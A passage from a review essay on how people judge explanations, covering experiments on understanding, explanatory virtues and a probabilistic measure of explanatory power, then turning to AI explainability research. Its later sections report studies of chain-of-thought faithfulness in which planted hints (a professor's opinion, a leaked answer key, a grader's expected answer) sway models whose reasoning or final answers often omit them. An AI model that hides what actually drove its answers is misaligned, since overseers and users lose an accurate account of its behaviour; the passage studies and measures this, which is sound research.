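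| Text too complex for anyone | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| Text about properties too exotic for anyone to grasp | −0.86 | −1.1 |
| Computer simulation too complex for anyone | −0.61 | −0.37 |

People with less training rated all three incomprehensible descriptions significantly lower than the accurate one that scientists understood. People with more training rated only the text about exotic properties significantly lower, after a correction for the number of comparisons. Braverman and colleagues suggest that people with scientific training know how often researchers find ways to analyse and visualise complex systems, so they may not see complexity as a permanent barrier. But the more trained group gave only 22 to 32 ratings for each kind of description, too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

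The same caution applies to accuracy. The less trained group rated false descriptions much lower than accurate ones, while the difference in the more trained group was smaller and not significant. Braverman and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that scientists do not require explanations to be accurate. If they are right, many scientists would call a loan denial letter an explanation even if it named the wrong feature as the cause. This is a reason to be careful about basing a standard for explanations on how people use the word.

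### The side-effect effect

To vary what people believed about someone's understanding without changing the explanation itself, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo used a finding that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003. A businessman learns that a profitable plan will harm the environment, says he doesn't care, and goes ahead. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the plan will help the environment instead, and he is just as indifferent, most people say he did not help it intentionally. This asymmetry is called the side-effect effect. Later researchers also found it in judgements about what the businessman knew, and when he broke a norm unrelated to morality.

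On one account, which Lombrozo developed with Kevin Uttich, the effect arises because breaking a norm reveals more about a person's mind than following it does. Someone who knowingly breaks a norm must have a reason strong enough to outweigh it. If this is right, a judgement that changes with whether someone broke a norm probably depends on beliefs about that person's mental states.

The marker is imperfect, partly because people also assign more causal responsibility for a result to someone who breaks a norm, and causing something is not a mental state. Shepherd and Justus also cite research in which the original effect varied with question order and people's personalities, and in which a significant minority did not show it at all.

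In Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo's stories, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also raise carbon emissions by 25%. The chairman always says that he cares only about profit, and starts the programme. The industry's limit on the increase is 5% in one version, so the programme breaks the norm, and 45% in another, so it complies. Other versions use a convention about the colour of the company's products.

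Judgements of understanding showed the effect in the first experiment, which had 209 US participants. When the programme broke the norm, participants agreed more strongly, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the chairman knew and understood what it would do and why. The effect size, partial eta squared (ηp²), was 0.059, which Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo call moderate. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for, after setting aside the variation due to other factors.

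In the second experiment, 292 new participants also rated whether the vice-president had offered an explanation of why the programme would have its side effect. When the programme broke the norm, the average rating rose from 5.46 to 5.80 for explanation and from 4.66 to 5.30 for the chairman's understanding. The combined effect was small to medium (ηp² = 0.031). Participants' estimates of whether a faulty recorder had captured the conversation did not differ significantly, so they were not giving higher ratings to everything in the norm-breaking stories. A follow-up with 1,253 people found a similar gap in explanation ratings, 5.26 against 4.94, but the norm accounted for less than 1% of the variation (ηp² = 0.008).

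Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one factor's effect passes through another. The norm's effect on explanation ratings appeared to pass through understanding ratings, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.37. For the reverse path, from explanation to understanding, the interval was −0.01 to 0.27. They take this as evidence that judgements of explanation depend on judgements of understanding, rather than the reverse. But this is weak evidence about the direction, because the second interval only just includes zero and overlaps most of the first.

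### Fixing who understands

The third experiment is better evidence, because the researchers manipulated understanding directly. They told 382 participants whether the vice-president understood why the programme would harm the environment, and whether the chairman did. Both men were always certain that it would. The vice-president's description of how it would do so was the same in every version. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7, of whether he had offered an explanation:

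| | Chairman understood | Chairman did not understand |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president understood | 5.70 | 4.78 |
| Vice-president did not understand | 3.93 | 3.08 |

The speaker's understanding had a large effect on the explanation ratings (ηp² = 0.186), and the listener's had a medium one (ηp² = 0.055). The side-effect effect disappeared from these ratings, which averaged 4.40 when the programme broke the norm and 4.33 when it did not. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo infer that understanding is the mental state that matters. If people also took the chairman's desires into account, for example, breaking the norm should still have affected the ratings.

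Breaking the norm raised the explanation rating by about half a point among participants who read that the chairman understood, more than in the second experiment, but lowered it by 0.4 among those who read that he did not. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo report that neither difference was significant by itself, but that the two differed significantly from each other. The average effect therefore vanished partly because the two differences cancelled out, which weakens the inference that only understanding matters.

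The table also suggests that people don't strictly require the listener to understand, since the average rating was still above the midpoint of 4 when only the vice-president understood. People seem to think that understanding makes a set of words more of an explanation, not that the words must be understood to count as one at all.

### Rival readings

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo consider whether people might infer understanding from the presence of an explanation, rather than the reverse. They argue that this would not account for the third experiment, where understanding was part of the story and changing it changed the explanation ratings.

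They also consider whether breaking a norm makes the chairman or vice-president seem more of a cause of the harm, so that the harm seems better explained. But participants rated an explanation of why the programme would cause harm, not of why the chairman's decision would. Making an earlier cause seem more important can also make later causes seem less important, which would push the ratings in the opposite direction.

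A more serious alternative is that understanding is only evidence of a good explanation, just as a high exam mark is evidence of good teaching without being part of it. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo reply that this interpretation does not predict the one-way result of the mediation analysis or the disappearance of the side-effect effect. Neither point is strong, because the two intervals overlap closely and the averages cancel out.

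The evidence reading also fits the most surprising result, that the speaker's understanding mattered more than the listener's. Achinstein's theory and Wilkenfeld's own earlier work both give priority to the audience's understanding, so neither predicts this. But the result makes sense if people use understanding to judge how good the vice-president's words were. A speaker who doesn't understand the subject has probably left out something important, while a listener may fail to understand even a good explanation. Participants read only a short account of what the vice-president told the chairman, so they could guess about the rest.

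Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo describe much of their work as a conceptual replication of the gamma-ray studies, meaning that it tests the same idea by a different method. The two sets of results agree, which makes it more likely that understanding affects how people use the word "explanation". However, all three teams recruited their lay participants in the United States, so the results may not carry over to other languages.

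### What usage can settle

*Metaphysical Explanation* distinguishes two judgements that these experiments might conflate: whether a statement of the form "x because y" is true, and whether stating it counts as an explanation for a particular person. The study treats the findings about understanding as evidence about the second judgement. This interpretation fits the third experiment, in which people judged what the vice-president had offered the chairman. It fits the gamma-ray studies less well, because their questions were about the model itself. A monist can hold that understanding matters to the second judgement but not to the first.

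In the same study, 867 US participants considered three cases in which philosophers usually accept an explanation in only one direction. Philosophers say, for instance, that someone is stressed because of the state of their brain, and not the reverse. Participants accepted explanations in both directions in all three cases. They may have been right about stress, since stress and brain chemistry plausibly affect each other. But they also accepted both directions for a set and its only member. If theories had to follow usage, philosophers would have to give up the principle that explanation normally runs one way, which rules out explaining the height of the flagpole by its shadow.

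Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo argue that philosophers should start by assuming that the ordinary and technical concepts of explanation are continuous, because a theory that departs too far from ordinary usage may describe something else. They do not claim that their results show how people ought to use the word "explanation". Even philosophers who reject the assumption of continuity can use the results to look for biases in their own judgements.

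Shepherd and Justus give usage a smaller role. They defend Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for a purpose. The new concept should also be similar to the old one, more fruitful and, if possible, simpler. Fruitfulness matters more than similarity, and for an empirical concept it means helping scientists find well-confirmed generalisations. Experiments on usage prepare for explication by showing where a concept is vague or combines several ideas. The ordinary concept of innateness, for example, combines being fixed, being typical of a species and serving a purpose. Biological traits often have only some of these features, so biologists may do better to separate them.

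"Explanation" may need the same treatment. One replacement could require only accurate information about what an output depends on, and another could also require that a named audience can use that information to answer certain questions. The experiments don't determine which is better, and neither does Carnap's test of fruitfulness when the concept is partly about what people ought to do, as when a law entitles applicants to an explanation. For some concepts of that sort, Shepherd and Justus propose asking whether the replacement helps people achieve their goals. This is a better way to choose a standard for AI explanations than a survey of usage. But the surveys are still a useful warning to anyone drafting such a law, because many applicants will expect an "explanation" to be something a person can understand.

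### The printout and the three views

Braverman and colleagues' incomprehensible simulation is the most similar of these cases to the printout of the lender's network. Both groups rated it slightly below neutral on average, and individual ratings varied widely.

A monist who accepts the counterfactual theory should say that the printout is an explanation, or at least contains one, because it entails the denial and determines what the network would have done with any other application. The monist then has to account for people's reluctance to agree, and can say that they are judging whether the printout would explain anything to them. This fits Craver's view that an explanation's success depends on structures in the world.

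A developer can answer any what-if question about the network by running it on a computer. If understanding were just the ability to get such answers, the developer would already understand the network, which seems wrong. The ability presumably has to belong to the person rather than to the person and the computer together, so an account of understanding has to mention human limits even if an account of explanation does not.

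Pluralists about concepts can say that the printout is an explanation by one standard but not by another. The ratings are compatible with this, but they would look much the same if everyone applied a single vague standard uncertainly. Pluralists must also say which standard a lender has to meet when the law requires an explanation.

On the purpose-first view, the printout does not explain the denial to the applicant, but it might be what a developer needs to search the network with other software. Defenders of this view have to decide whether someone must actually understand the denial through the printout, or whether it is enough that someone could. If someone must, the printout will become an explanation when a researcher first makes sense of it, although nothing in it will have changed. If the possibility is enough, the printout may already be an explanation, but nobody can tell yet.

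## What makes people rate one explanation above another

In most experiments on explanation, participants judge how good an explanation is or which of two is better, not whether something is an explanation at all. Philosophers and psychologists call a feature that makes an explanation better an explanatory virtue, and their lists usually include simplicity, breadth and detail about mechanism. People prefer simple explanations in some experiments and complex ones in others. Colombo's psychological argument that people have several concepts of explanation depends on variation of this kind, because if everyone applied the same virtues in the same way, the ratings would give us little reason to accept its conclusion.

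### Simple and complex explanations

Suppose Cheryl has nausea, weight gain and fatigue. She may be pregnant, or she may have a stomach virus and mononucleosis and have also stopped exercising. In *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, Lombrozo describes an early experiment in which people strongly preferred the pregnancy explanation. This is weak evidence that they value simplicity, because three independent causes are also less likely to occur together than one is to occur alone.

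In Lombrozo's own experiments, participants learned how common each disease was and then gave the most satisfying explanation of a patient's symptoms. When one disease and a pair of diseases were equally likely, most people chose the single disease. A majority chose the pair only when it was ten times as likely. But when the experimenters directly stated the probability of each explanation, people chose the likelier one, even if it involved two causes. People seem to use simplicity as a guide when they cannot easily work out the probabilities.

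Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020), in *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, found a similar limit. They asked 221 students at Nagoya University to act as doctors and estimate the probability that a patient had either one invented disease or two. The students knew how common the disease or the pair was. The number of diseases had no significant effect on their estimates, but the number of symptoms the diagnosis explained had a large one. In a second experiment, instruction about the structure of explanations made simplicity matter more. These results concern how probable an explanation seems, which can differ from how good it is.

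People's ratings also depend on what they count as simple. Suppose a patient is tired and has lost weight. One explanation is that the patient has insomnia and a poor appetite. Another is that depression caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite. The second has three causes instead of two, but leaves only one unexplained. People chose explanations of this second type more often than the probabilities justified, so they seem to minimise the number of unexplained causes rather than the total number of causes.

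People show the opposite preference when they read explanations written for the public. Researchers took 24 explanations from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers to difficult questions. The texts covered eight questions about history, health, law and social policy. Each of 235 US participants read one and rated its quality and twenty other features. Better-rated explanations also seemed more complex (R = 0.49) and had more starting causes (R = 0.64), the unexplained causes that people minimise when they diagnose a patient. These correlations come from only 24 texts, and longer and better-written texts also got higher ratings.

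The same researchers then ran an experiment with 90 people and six questions, including why China's population was growing despite its one-child policy. For each question, a participant read one of two explanations with different causes, or a text that combined both. The combined text had the higher average rating for all six questions. Participants also rated the combined texts as more detailed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of causes.

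The two preferences conflict less than they seem to. Someone who diagnoses a patient must decide which causes are real, and each extra disease is another claim that could be false. The readers of the Reddit texts seem to have asked whether the causes were enough to account for the outcome, taking for granted that they were real. One text about China cited a falling death rate, although the rate had risen slightly since the policy began. Adding a cause can never raise P(causes | explanandum), but it usually raises P(explanandum | causes). A person with a single concept of explanation could care about both probabilities and pay more attention to whichever one the task makes uncertain.

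### Details that do no explanatory work

Some philosophers, including Strevens, think an explanation improves when it leaves out details that made no difference to whether the event happened. *Concreteness and abstraction in everyday explanation* (Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people agree. In one of its stories, Michael has a road accident after drinking. The concrete explanation cites eight vodka shots and three glasses of gin and tonic, while the abstract one cites "an excessive amount of alcohol". A third version adds an irrelevant detail, that he drank them at Joe's bar. Participants rated such explanations on a slider from "poor" to "excellent".

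| Comparison | Participants | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete or abstract | 60 | 77.1 and 67.3 |
| Concrete, without or with an irrelevant detail | 61 | 76.2 and 69.7 |
| The same comparison with new stories | 44 | 74.7 and 73.7 (not significantly different) |
| Concrete but obscure, or abstract | 36 | 68.2 and 82.5 |

In the last comparison, the concrete explanation of a warehouse fire cited ethyl chloride, and the abstract one cited a highly flammable material. People preferred the abstract explanation, reversing the earlier preference for detail, because someone who doesn't know that ethyl chloride burns easily can't tell from its name why there was a fire.

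Two earlier experiments, each with 61 people, used longer stories about a landslide and a poor strawberry harvest. Participants again rated the abstract explanations lowest. They rated explanations with three irrelevant details, such as the hill's distance from a lilac festival, about as highly as explanations without them, even though they recognised that these details had little to do with the cause. Their ratings therefore did not simply follow their judgements about causes.

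Irrelevant science can have a stronger effect. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological phenomena, some with mostly irrelevant neuroscience added. According to Lombrozo, participants were generally good at telling the two apart, but the neuroscience made the bad explanations seem less bad to non-experts. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also found in 2015 that superfluous neuroscience made explanations more appealing.

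In later experiments, irrelevant information from other, more basic sciences had the same effect as neuroscience. Explanations of psychological phenomena also seemed better when they were longer or mentioned the brain, and irrelevant mathematics made the research in a scientific abstract seem better. Lombrozo calls such features "explanatory vices", but suggests that people's preference for them may be a side effect of sensible habits, since technical language is often a sign of expertise and longer explanations usually contain more information.

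Bechlivanidis and colleagues offer a more charitable interpretation of people's preference for detail. Detail helps an insurance agent who wants to understand one accident as fully as possible, while an explanation that applies to many accidents is more useful to a policymaker who wants to prevent similar ones. Their experiments did not give participants either of these aims, so this interpretation is still a conjecture. Aronowitz and Lombrozo, in *Abstractive Explanation, Experiential Explanation*, observe that people often answer why-questions with stories that contain concrete details, whereas most theories of what explanations are for would lead us to expect abstract, general relationships. If such stories are a separate kind of explanation, people who prefer detail are not necessarily making a mistake.

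### Credible hypotheses

Colombo, Bucher and Sprenger (2017), in *Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power*, examined the role of people's prior beliefs. Participants read short reports of invented studies. Two reports supported hypotheses that people in a pre-test had found credible: that anabolic steroids are associated with physical strength, and that well-being is associated with frequent smiling. The other two supported implausible hypotheses, such as that eating pizza is associated with immunity to flu. Participants rated how far they agreed that the hypothesis explained each report's results, from −3 to +3.

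All five experiments varied credibility and one other factor. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, the measure that Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo used.

| Participants | Other factor | Effect of credibility | Effect of the other factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 | "Leads to" or "is associated with" | 0.30 | Not significant |
| 208 | "Causes" or "is associated with" | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| 207 | Sample of about 10,000 or about 5 people | 0.29 | 0.13 |
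| 203 | Strong or weak association, in numbers | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 208 | Strong or weak association, with pie charts | 0.16 | 0.42 |

In the first experiment, credible hypotheses had an average rating of 1.14 and incredible ones 0.26. The word "causes" raised ratings only for incredible hypotheses. This matters for headlines, which often claim causes for surprising findings.

In the reports with a strong association, 42% of steroid users were exceptionally strong, compared with 6% of other participants. In those with a weak association, the figures were 22% and 20%. When the reports gave only numbers, a strong association raised ratings only for credible hypotheses. When they included pie charts, it raised ratings for incredible ones too. Colombo and colleagues conclude that other virtues count mainly for hypotheses that people find credible.

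That conclusion depends on only four hypotheses. In the last three experiments, the hypotheses also had the form "X co-occurs with Y", so they did little more than restate the results. Someone who denies that such a hypothesis about pizza explains the results may just be expressing disbelief in it. The experiments are good evidence that belief affects answers to questions about explanation, but weaker evidence that credibility is part of what makes an explanation good.

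### Mechanisms and associations

In *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, Vasil and Lombrozo (2022) invented relationships that nobody would expect, so that prior beliefs would not affect participants' judgments. One invented survey recorded whether 160 coastal residents were raising twins and whether they detected an approaching tsunami early. Participants saw a table showing how often the two went together. Some also read about a mechanism by which raising twins trains people to notice fine differences, which helps them notice subtle changes in the environment before a tsunami.

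Some participants rated how strongly raising twins caused early detection. Others rated "because they are raising twins" as an explanation of it, or rated their understanding of the relationship. The five experiments had more than 1,700 participants. The table shows how many points the causal and explanation ratings rose on a 1-to-9 scale when the association went from none to perfect or when participants read about a mechanism.

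| Experiment | Gain from association: cause | Gain from association: explanation | Gain from mechanism: cause | Gain from mechanism: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 4.33 | 3.40 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 1b | 4.23 | 3.53 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 5.07 | 3.09 | 0.44 | 1.04 |
| 3 | Not varied | Not varied | 1.37 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 3.34 | 2.77 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

Association consistently mattered more for causal ratings than for explanation ratings, though the difference was only marginal in experiment 4. Mechanism mattered significantly more for explanation ratings in experiments 2, 3 and 4. The difference in experiment 1a was in the same direction but not significant, perhaps because participants had first completed a long exercise on reading data tables. In experiment 1b, the text mentioned only that some pathway existed, and this did not significantly raise either rating.

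These results concern a difference between two kinds of judgement, and do not mean that people cared more about mechanism than association when rating explanations. In experiment 2, a perfect association raised explanation ratings by about three points, while a mechanism raised them by only one.

Experiment 4 suggests why mechanisms might matter more for explanation. Participants judged which of two people was more likely to detect a tsunami early. A strong association made them more confident about another parent of twins, but not about an expert at spotting forged paintings. The mechanism raised their confidence in both cases, and more so for the forgery expert, who also has practice at noticing fine differences. Vasil and Lombrozo argue that people value mechanisms in explanations because mechanisms help them deal with unfamiliar cases.

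### A measure of explanatory power

Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, propose a formula for one virtue. They think that a hypothesis is powerful to the extent that it makes the explanandum less surprising. If h is the hypothesis and e is the explanandum, its power is:

E(e, h) = [P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)]

Schupbach and Sprenger's formula for explanatory power has a value of 1 if the hypothesis guarantees the explanandum, −1 if it rules it out, and 0 if it makes no difference. They derive the formula from several conditions. One is that adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis must not change its power, so the detail about Joe's bar would not affect the score.

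Suppose that 67% of the balls in urn A are white and 33% are black, and that every ball in urn B is white. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball from it, so the probability of drawing white is 0.835. The ball is white. The hypothesis that they picked urn B guarantees a white ball, so its power is 1. For the hypothesis that they picked urn A, P(A | white) = 0.335 / 0.835 = 0.40, and P(A | black) = 1 because only urn A contains black balls. Its power is therefore (0.40 − 1) / (0.40 + 1) = −0.43. The power is negative because picking urn A lowers the probability of a white ball from 0.835 to 0.67, even though white is still more likely than black.

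Lombrozo reports that the measure captured people's ratings in a simple probabilistic task better than rival measures. *Explanatory Value and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Colombo, Bucher and colleagues, 2015) describes another experiment with urns, which suggests a limit to this success. Each of 671 Dutch students read one story about urns, taxis or a knee injury, all with the same probabilities, and rated one hypothesis from 1 to 7. The ratings below are averages of the answers to three questions, about cause, explanation and understanding. Each cell gives results for hypotheses with an initial probability of 25%, 50% and 75%.

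| Hypothesis and ball | Value of the measure | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Urn B, white | 1, 1, 1 | 4.72, 4.66, 4.63 |
| Urn A, black | 0.69, 0.43, 0.20 | 4.81, 4.58, 4.64 |
| Urn A, white | −0.69, −0.43, −0.20 | 3.02, 3.05, 3.12 |
| Urn B, black | −1, −1, −1 | 2.02, 1.95, 1.88 |

The measure separates the hypotheses that people rated highly from those they rated poorly. But for urn A, its value changes a lot with the initial probability, while the ratings hardly change. People also rated the top two rows about equally, although the measure differs between them by as much as 0.8. The comparison is imperfect because the ratings cover more than explanation, but it suggests that people don't track the formula closely but do notice whether a hypothesis makes the result more expected.

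The measure also ignores credibility, which mattered a lot in the 2017 experiments. For a single person in the steroid study, it rates the power of steroid use to explain exceptional strength at 0.39 when the association is strong and 0.02 when it is weak. It would assign the same values to pizza and flu if the figures were the same, but people rate such hypotheses differently.

This is not necessarily a fault. Schupbach and Sprenger allow that there may be other concepts of explanatory power, and they apply the formula only to hypotheses that already count as explanations. Without that restriction, the formula would give a falling barometer some power to explain a storm.

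People who agree about the concept can still disagree about the formula. Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori also think that explanatory power is about reducing surprise, but they propose a different measure. Suppose a coin lands tails ten times in a row. The hypothesis that the coin is fair explains this poorly. If a thousand facts about rolls of fair dice are added to the explanandum, the hypothesis's score on Schupbach and Sprenger's measure rises towards 0, but Crupi and Tentori think it should stay as low as before. Schupbach and Sprenger (2014), in *Explanatory Power and Explanatory Justice*, reply that the coin's fairness is irrelevant to almost everything in the enlarged explanandum, so its score should be close to 0, the value for irrelevance. Both sides are specifying the same concept, so the disagreement between their measures is not evidence that there are several concepts.

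### Several concepts, changing weights or bias

People's ratings may vary for at least three reasons. People may have several concepts of explanation and switch between them. They may have one concept that includes several virtues, and weigh these virtues differently in different situations. Or they may be biased, and give higher ratings for features that have no value under any concept of explanation.

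People do not seem to have one standard for single events and another for general claims. The most promising evidence of such a switch came from Colombo and colleagues' 2015 experiments. The strength of an association had a large effect in the stories about single events, such as drawing a ball, but no significant effect when 237 people judged general claims, such as that coffee causes high blood pressure. The researchers suggested that this might make pluralism about explanatory reasoning more attractive. But two of the 2017 experiments used general claims and found large effects of association. Vasil and Lombrozo also asked some participants about coastal residents in general and others about one resident. The difference did not significantly affect ratings in experiments 1a and 1b, which had 972 participants in total.

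Changes in how much weight people give each virtue explain most of the other results better than changes in their concept of explanation. People rely on simplicity more when probabilities are unclear than when they are stated. They like detail until it hides the cause. It would be odd to say that they adopt a new concept of explanation whenever a story uses an unfamiliar chemical name. But this interpretation is hard to refute, because one can describe almost any change in ratings as a change in weights. It needs to predict which virtues will matter in a situation before anyone has seen the ratings.

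Bias is the most natural interpretation of the effect of irrelevant neuroscience, particularly since the neuroscience misled non-experts more than experts. The effect of the irrelevant details about the landslide is harder to interpret. Participants knew that these details were not causes, which suggests a mistake, but the details may have helped them picture the event.

The difference between causal and explanation ratings shows that people do not treat "explains" as a synonym for "causes". It does not support the claim that people have several concepts of explanation, because each word could still express a single concept. In the 2015 ratings, explanation went together with cause and understanding, and less closely with truth and probability. But the students answered only one question that used the word "explains", so their answers could not reveal two meanings of it either.

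Most of these results are also averages over many people. If a majority chooses two diseases only when they are ten times as likely as one, each person may be weighing simplicity against probability, or some people may care only about simplicity and others only about probability. Researchers would need many ratings from each person to tell the difference.

A better experiment could build on the example of the insurance agent and the policymaker. Participants would rate many true explanations of car accidents, some abstract, some concrete and some with irrelevant details. The researchers would tell participants whether the aim was to settle a claim or to prevent other accidents. Later, the researchers would point out the irrelevant details and let participants revise their ratings.

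If irrelevant details raise ratings through bias, their effect should shrink when participants revise their ratings. If people have one concept of explanation with changing weights, their preference for detail should depend on their aim, and most disagreement should disappear once they share an aim and know the same facts. If people have several concepts, some disagreement should remain even then, and either people should fall into distinct groups or the same person should switch between two patterns of rating.

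Distinct groups could still reflect different tastes, so the researchers would need one more test. They could describe to participants two people who share an aim and agree on every fact, but disagree about whether something explains the accident. If participants have several concepts, they should say that both people can be right because the two mean different things by "explains". If participants think that one of the two must be mistaken, that would be evidence for a single concept.

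## Do convincing AI explanations tell the truth about the system or help its users?

People rate explanations more highly when the explanations contain irrelevant neuroscience or support what the reader already believes. Developers would still like to rely on ratings, because asking people to rate an explanation is much easier than testing whether it is correct or useful. But ratings can replace those tests only if the explanations people like best also describe the model correctly or help people use it.

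### Plausible pictures

An explanation of how a model classified an image can easily be plausible without being faithful. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog" because of the grass in the background, a saliency map that highlights the dog will look convincing but misrepresent what the classifier used.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones. This removed what the networks had learned, but some saliency maps barely changed, so those maps can't have depended much on it. Nauta and colleagues report that the same research also found that saliency maps can look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without classifying anything. The outline of a dog seems a reasonable explanation for the label "dog", so someone who only looks at the map is unlikely to notice the problem.

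A poor-looking map is not necessarily the explanation method's fault either. Wang and Wang took an untrained network that classified about 0.1% of photographs correctly, and altered the photographs imperceptibly to push the network towards the right labels. It then classified 99.96% of them correctly, while the trained version of the same network managed 72% on the original photographs. Grad-CAM's maps picked out the objects neatly for the trained network but not for the untrained one. Wang and Wang argue that this is no reason to blame Grad-CAM, because the two networks work in very different ways. The untrained network's maps may be faithful, but the experiment does not establish this.

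Wang and Wang's other example is more conclusive because it uses a simple model of handwritten digits, in which each pixel's exact contribution is its value times a weight. The explanations scored 100% on the Pointing Game, a metric that checks whether the most important pixel lies inside a box people have drawn around the object. They then changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it contributed most to every digit's score. This raised all the digits' scores equally, so the model gave the same answers as before, but the Pointing Game score fell to 0 even though the explanations were still exactly right.

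The Pointing Game therefore measures plausibility even though nobody rates the explanations. Plausibility can also influence which metrics people trust. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about automated scores for explanations. One said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it."

### Planted hints

Researchers can check a language model's explanation in words by planting a known influence on its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the model's chain of thought acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

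Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. For each question, all the hints pointed to the same wrong answer. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint.
2. Ask it again with a hint.
3. Count the hint as an influence only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. In those cases, have another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

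The score is a simple proportion:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The judge found an acknowledgement in 7,161 of 10,276 influenced answers (69.7%). Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. The increase does not show that the model had become more honest, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and the model may have changed since the earlier test.

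Faithfulness scores depend heavily on the choice of judge. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same answers by a second method. It accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor said", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Rate from the single judge | Rate from phrases and panel |
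|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, is missing because it added no text for a judge to look for. The second method gave an overall rate of 82.6% and ranked Qwen3.5-27B first, while the single judge ranked it seventh. Much of this disagreement comes from the methods' different criteria. A model can mention the professor's opinion without saying that it relied on that opinion, and the mention alone is enough to pass the phrase search. For the professor hint, 883 answers passed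 only the second method and two passed only the single judge.

Users may see less than either judge did. In a rough count of keywords, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B referred to it in 93% of its reasoning but never in its final answers. If an app displays only the final answer, the lower figures describe what its users see.

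The test also depends on models following the hints. On average, a hint changed between 20% and 45% of a model's answers, so each model's score covers a different set of questions, and a model that ignored every hint would have no score. In its alignment assessment of the newer Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic calls the model's verbalized reasoning "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". This differs from what the test measures, because reasoning can accurately indicate what a model will do while omitting something that influenced it.

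### Omissions and false explanations

An explanation can leave out an influence without containing anything false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, since no short text can list everything that affects a large network's output. They applied two other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. In one they replaced the reasoning with three dots, and in the other they made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. Each time, they checked whether the answer changed. For every task and hint, at least half of the eligible cases from one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, passed the unlearning test.

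These tests are evidence that the reasoning affects the answer, but someone who reads the reasoning may still not learn why the model changed its answer. A model could respond to the professor's opinion by generating an argument for the professor's answer, and then choose that answer because of the argument. Zaman and Srivastava found that part of a hint's effect can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint.

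They also had the models answer each question many times, and estimated the chance that at least one of several responses would mention the hint. With 16 responses and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% for gemma-3-4b, but below 50% for the other two models. More responses hardly helped when the hint was in the metadata or in visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase for the professor hint as a sign that many omissions are only incompleteness. But a user normally gets one response. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it is:

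1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A figure near 90% is therefore compatible with a model that usually leaves the hint out.

How much an omission matters depends on what the reader needs to know. Suppose a lender's model used applicants' religion as well as their payment history. A rejection letter that cited only a late payment might be true, but it would mislead a regulator looking for discrimination.

### Explanations that add no information

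An explanation can also be true but useless. A placebic explanation, for example, has the form of an explanation but adds no information. The idea comes from a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people accept less informative excuses when the inconvenience is small.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether ratings can detect such explanations. They asked 189 people in the United States to choose the age at which invented people should claim Social Security, the public pension, to get the largest total payout. The best age depends on lifespan, marital status and the size of the benefits, and a public calculator supplied the correct answers. Participants practised on ten scenarios and saw the correct ages after each one. There were three groups of 63:

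- **Actionable:** an "AI agent" gave reasons that people could apply to new scenarios, such as that this person has a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly payments.
- **Placebic:** the agent gave explanations such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual.
- **None:** participants saw the correct ages without an explanation.

All three groups then did ten more scenarios without help, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

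| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |

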